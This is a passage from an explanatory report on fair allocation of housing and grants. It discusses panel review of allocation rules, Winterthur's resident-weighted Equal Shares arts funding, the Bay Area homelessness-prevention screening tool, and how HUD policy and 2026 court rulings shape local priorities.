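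The minutes record every member's figure and reasons. Suppose the majority's reason is that group 2 starts far behind and gains 50 points from a unit, while the members who wanted equal shares distrust that estimate. Because these reasons are on record, the losing side can argue that the estimate is wrong, or that the agency did not follow the rule, without persuading anyone to change their values. This would meet Daniels and Sabin's condition that people be able to challenge a decision and get it revised.

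The panel also sets a review date, and it should agree beforehand on how to respond to a bad result. If a unit turns out to add only 39 points for group 2, members could reasonably disagree about what to do. Those who care about outcomes will want to move to 24/76, the most equal split that still keeps the gap under 10, while those who wanted equal shares will say that the reason for departing from them no longer holds. Reopening the vote seems fairer than letting the software change the split automatically.

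However, a review after one year would prove little about the estimates' accuracy. With 100 people in each group, chance typically moves the measured gap by about six points, so the gap would exceed 10 points nearly half the time even if every estimate were correct. With 400 people in each group, chance would move it by about three points. The panel could check after one year whether staff had followed the rule, and judge the estimates after four years.

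### Residents who set the weights

Residents of Winterthur, Switzerland, have turned their own principles into a working algorithm, though for arts grants rather than housing. Each year a foundation invites people chosen by lot to distribute about 400,000 Swiss francs. In the 2025 round, a committee of 38 residents considered 121 proposals (Yang and Scheurer, 2025, *Komitee Equal Shares*).

The members first agreed on eight goals, and each divided 15 points among them. The totals became weights, from 19% for curiosity and learning to 6% for tradition and history. Members also said what share of the budget they should allocate by these goals, leaving the rest to individual votes. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, but the mean and the median were both about 50%, so the committee split the budget in half. The foundation published the goals in its call for proposals, so applicants knew how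 the committee would judge their proposals.

The algorithm gives every member and every goal a virtual budget. Each of the 36 members who attended the decision day had about 5,300 francs, and curiosity and learning had about 36,000. Small groups discussed how well projects served each goal and awarded points on its behalf. Then members awarded 20 points each as individuals. The support for a project p is

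S(p) = b_1 u_1(p) + b_2 u_2(p) + …

with one term for every member and every goal. Here b is what that member or goal has left to spend, and u(p), between 0 and 1, measures how strongly it supports the project. The algorithm finds the projects whose support covers their cost, funds the one with the most support, and splits the bill in proportion to support. It repeats this until it can afford no more projects.

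Suppose four members have 5,000 francs each, one goal has 20,000, and all five have a u of 0.1 for a project that costs 3,000. Their support adds up to 4,000 francs, which is enough to fund the project. Of the 3,000 francs, 1,500 comes from the goal's budget and 375 from each member's.

Everyone got a receipt showing what their budget had paid for. For example, a puppet theatre that tours the city by bicycle received 37 points from 17 individual members and 26 from the groups, and neither total would have been enough alone.

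The committee funded 43 projects. It would have funded 35 if it had worked down a list ranked by individual votes, or 33 if the list had been ranked by group points. Its projects scored a total of 86.0 against the eight goals, compared with 71.0 and 68.5 for the two lists. All three selections averaged roughly two points per project, so the committee's total was higher because it funded more and cheaper projects, not because those projects suited the goals better.

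The receipts are the part most worth copying, because a member who dislikes the result can trace it to a particular weight or vote. But the members saw theirs in a hurry at the end of a long day. People can also be satisfied with a procedure that they would be unable to challenge. Of the 32 members who answered a survey, 30 were satisfied or fairly satisfied with their opportunities to take part, yet several had not followed the method. One reported that some people distributed points arbitrarily because they did not realise small projects needed fewer points than large ones.

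A housing agency could let residents set the weights, then publish how many people in each batch got a home because of long waits, severe need or expected benefit. It could not pin clients' files to the walls for residents to vote on, as the committee did with its proposals.

### One screening tool in six places

In 2021, the nonprofit All Home convened a working group to design a shared approach to preventing homelessness in the San Francisco Bay Area. The resulting tool helps decide who gets one-off payments for overdue rent and similar costs, not who gets a home. In *Serving Highest Needs*, Klingmann and Gross (2026) analysed about 55,000 applications from Oakland and from San Francisco, Contra Costa, Napa, Solano and Sonoma counties.

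Applicants answer 14 to 20 questions if they have a low income and, in most cases, a recent hardship. They earn points for circumstances that make homelessness more likely, such as living without a lease. Each programme sets a threshold and prioritises people who reach it, along with anyone who has been homeless in the past two years. Programmes also vary the questions. San Francisco gives points to people who say they have been "pressured to move out", while the others require an overdue-rent notice or an eviction case.

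The money available largely determines the threshold. When San Francisco raised its threshold from 8 points to 10 in September 2023, the share of applicants it prioritised fell from 73% to 60%. Median scores lay between 6 and 9 in all six places, but Napa prioritised 77% of applicants and Solano 41%. The same family could therefore be prioritised in one county but not in another, mostly because of local budgets.

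The automatic priority for people who were recently homeless changed the decision for only about 1,900 people. Recently homeless people made up 36% of everyone prioritised, but 84% of them had enough points to qualify without the rule. The rule probably matters more where thresholds are high. In Solano and Sonoma, about two-thirds of the people prioritised had recently been homeless.

The tool prioritised 67% of Black applicants, 49% of Asian applicants and 75% of applicants aged 18 to 24. Klingmann and Gross warn against reading these differences as bias, because past homelessness and other risk factors are more common in some groups. An equity check of the scores alone would have missed differences in who was paid. Of the applicants whom the tool prioritised, 60% of Hispanic applicants had received money by March 2026, compared with 47% of White applicants and 44% of those aged 18 to 24.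 Some of those who had not been paid had moved, no longer needed help or did not answer when a caseworker called.

It would also have missed people who never applied. People aged 62 or over headed 30% of poor households with very high rents in these areas but submitted only 15% of applications. Households with an older person earn points for this, but only if they apply.

The programmes also did not always follow the written rule. Almost 6,000 people, a quarter of everyone paid, received money without reaching the threshold. Most of them were in San Francisco before 2023, probably because of the pandemic response. The analysis does not show whether the tool finds the people who would otherwise become homeless. A second study is under way to estimate how much the programmes reduce homelessness. All Home paid for the research, which is a further reason to wait for those results.

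### What carries over to another community

Nobody appears to have asked policymakers, providers, frontline workers and clients in several communities the same questions about what a matching system should achieve. The Bay Area data come closest to a common protocol, but they record who applied and who got help, not what anyone wanted the system to achieve. Deciding which findings will hold elsewhere therefore takes some judgement.

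The conflicts between goals will recur because they follow from arithmetic. Any score that relies on hospital and shelter records will have little data on people who avoid those places. The wish to keep a person in charge came up in both Los Angeles and Allegheny County, and it is also likely to recur.

The trade-offs between goals vary by place. In simulations for Los Angeles, either kind of parity reduced exits only slightly, but the reduction could be much larger in a place with fewer units or larger differences between groups. Even within the Bay Area, 67% of Oakland's applicants were Black, compared with 8% of Sonoma's, so an agreement about race in one place may have little relevance in the other. A community can reuse another's questions and list of options, but it should redo the predictions and the vote.

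A community should also recheck its rules from time to time. In 2024, Alameda County had a consultancy re-examine its assessments. Focus Strategies (2025) used about 8,500 of them to look for disparities between groups and test the risks of changing the criteria before the county changed anything. During the COVID-19 pandemic, HUD told communities in *Changes to Coordinated Entry Prioritization to Support and Respond to COVID-19* to review their priorities in light of who was most vulnerable to the virus.

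All Chicago, a nonprofit that works on the city's homelessness system, describes a priority score based on the needs and feedback of homeless people and service partners. A leadership team may change the scoring but should keep the same factors. This gives limited protection, because a factor that earns almost no points has almost no effect. In the dispute over donor lungs, the board kept every factor and changed the weights. Chicago could guarantee each factor a minimum share of the points.

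### What federal rules and funding leave open

HUD's *Notice on Prioritizing Persons Experiencing Chronic Homelessness* (2016) recommends, but does not require, that communities in the United States offer supportive housing first to the people who have been homeless longest and have the most severe needs. HUD did give communities extra points in its 2015 funding competition for adopting an earlier version of these priorities. Once a community writes an order of priority into its standards, every provider with a grant from the programme must follow it, so a local vote can bind providers without a new law.

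The notice accepts heavy use of emergency rooms, jails and psychiatric facilities as evidence of severe need. People in Allegheny County criticised this kind of measure. The notice also accepts serious health problems and, for young people and victims of domestic violence, a high risk of further harm, so a community can count suffering that no institution has recorded.

Other limits are firmer. A community may rank people by how much help they need but not by diagnosis or type of disability, and its rules must comply with civil-rights law. If the groups in the panel's example were racial groups, the agency probably could not hold 67 units for one of them. It would have to look for lawful criteria, such as time spent homeless, that narrowed the gap. Grant agreements also restrict who can receive some beds. In 2015, they dedicated 59,329 beds, about 32% of the supportive housing beds in the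 programme, to people with a disability who had been homeless for at least a year. Providers may offer these beds to others only when nobody in the area qualifies.

Funding is the less predictable constraint. In 2016, HUD encouraged Housing First, which gives people a permanent home without first requiring sobriety or treatment. Since 2025 it has tried to move funds away from that approach. *Five Ways HUD's Continuum of Care Funding Notices Would Undermine Effective Homelessness* (2026), from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposes the changes, describes two attempts, in funding notices of November 2025 and June 2026. It adds that Congress has so far refused to abolish the competitive grants and has increased their funding.

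Courts have mostly, but not always, ruled against HUD. At the end of June 2026, a federal judge found that HUD had broken the law, but she did not issue a permanent injunction (The Real Deal, *States defeat Trump administration in HUD homelessness funds case*, 2026). In August, another ruling went against the shift in homelessness funding (Schrank, *Court strikes down Trump administration bid to shift homelessness funds*, 2026). In September, an appeals court lifted a ban on the changes (Nehme, *Many in CT could lose housing as court OKs HUD funding changes*, 2026).

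On 20 November, a district court in Rhode Island struck down key parts of the 2026 notice that would have steered money away from supportive housing, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Bonta Secures Win in Lawsuit*, 2026). The judge also stopped HUD from making grants conditional on compliance with the president's executive orders, according to the National Homelessness Law Center (*Court strikes down Trump administration's homelessness policies for the fourth time*, 2026). The centre, which represented some of the plaintiffs, estimates that at least 97,000 people would have lost their homes under the changes. For now, communities can plan on supportive housing remaining eligible for the money, but a successful appeal or a new act of Congress could change that.

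A cut in funding can also change the effect of a local principle. Suppose the panel's community loses half of its 100 units and keeps its rule of a 10-point gap with shares as equal as possible. The split between groups 1 and 2 goes from 33/67 to 5/45, so group 1 loses 85% of its units and group 2 loses a third, although nobody voted for that. The panel should therefore write into the rule that a large change in supply brings the review forward, and should ask for a new menu before the software assigns the remaining homes.
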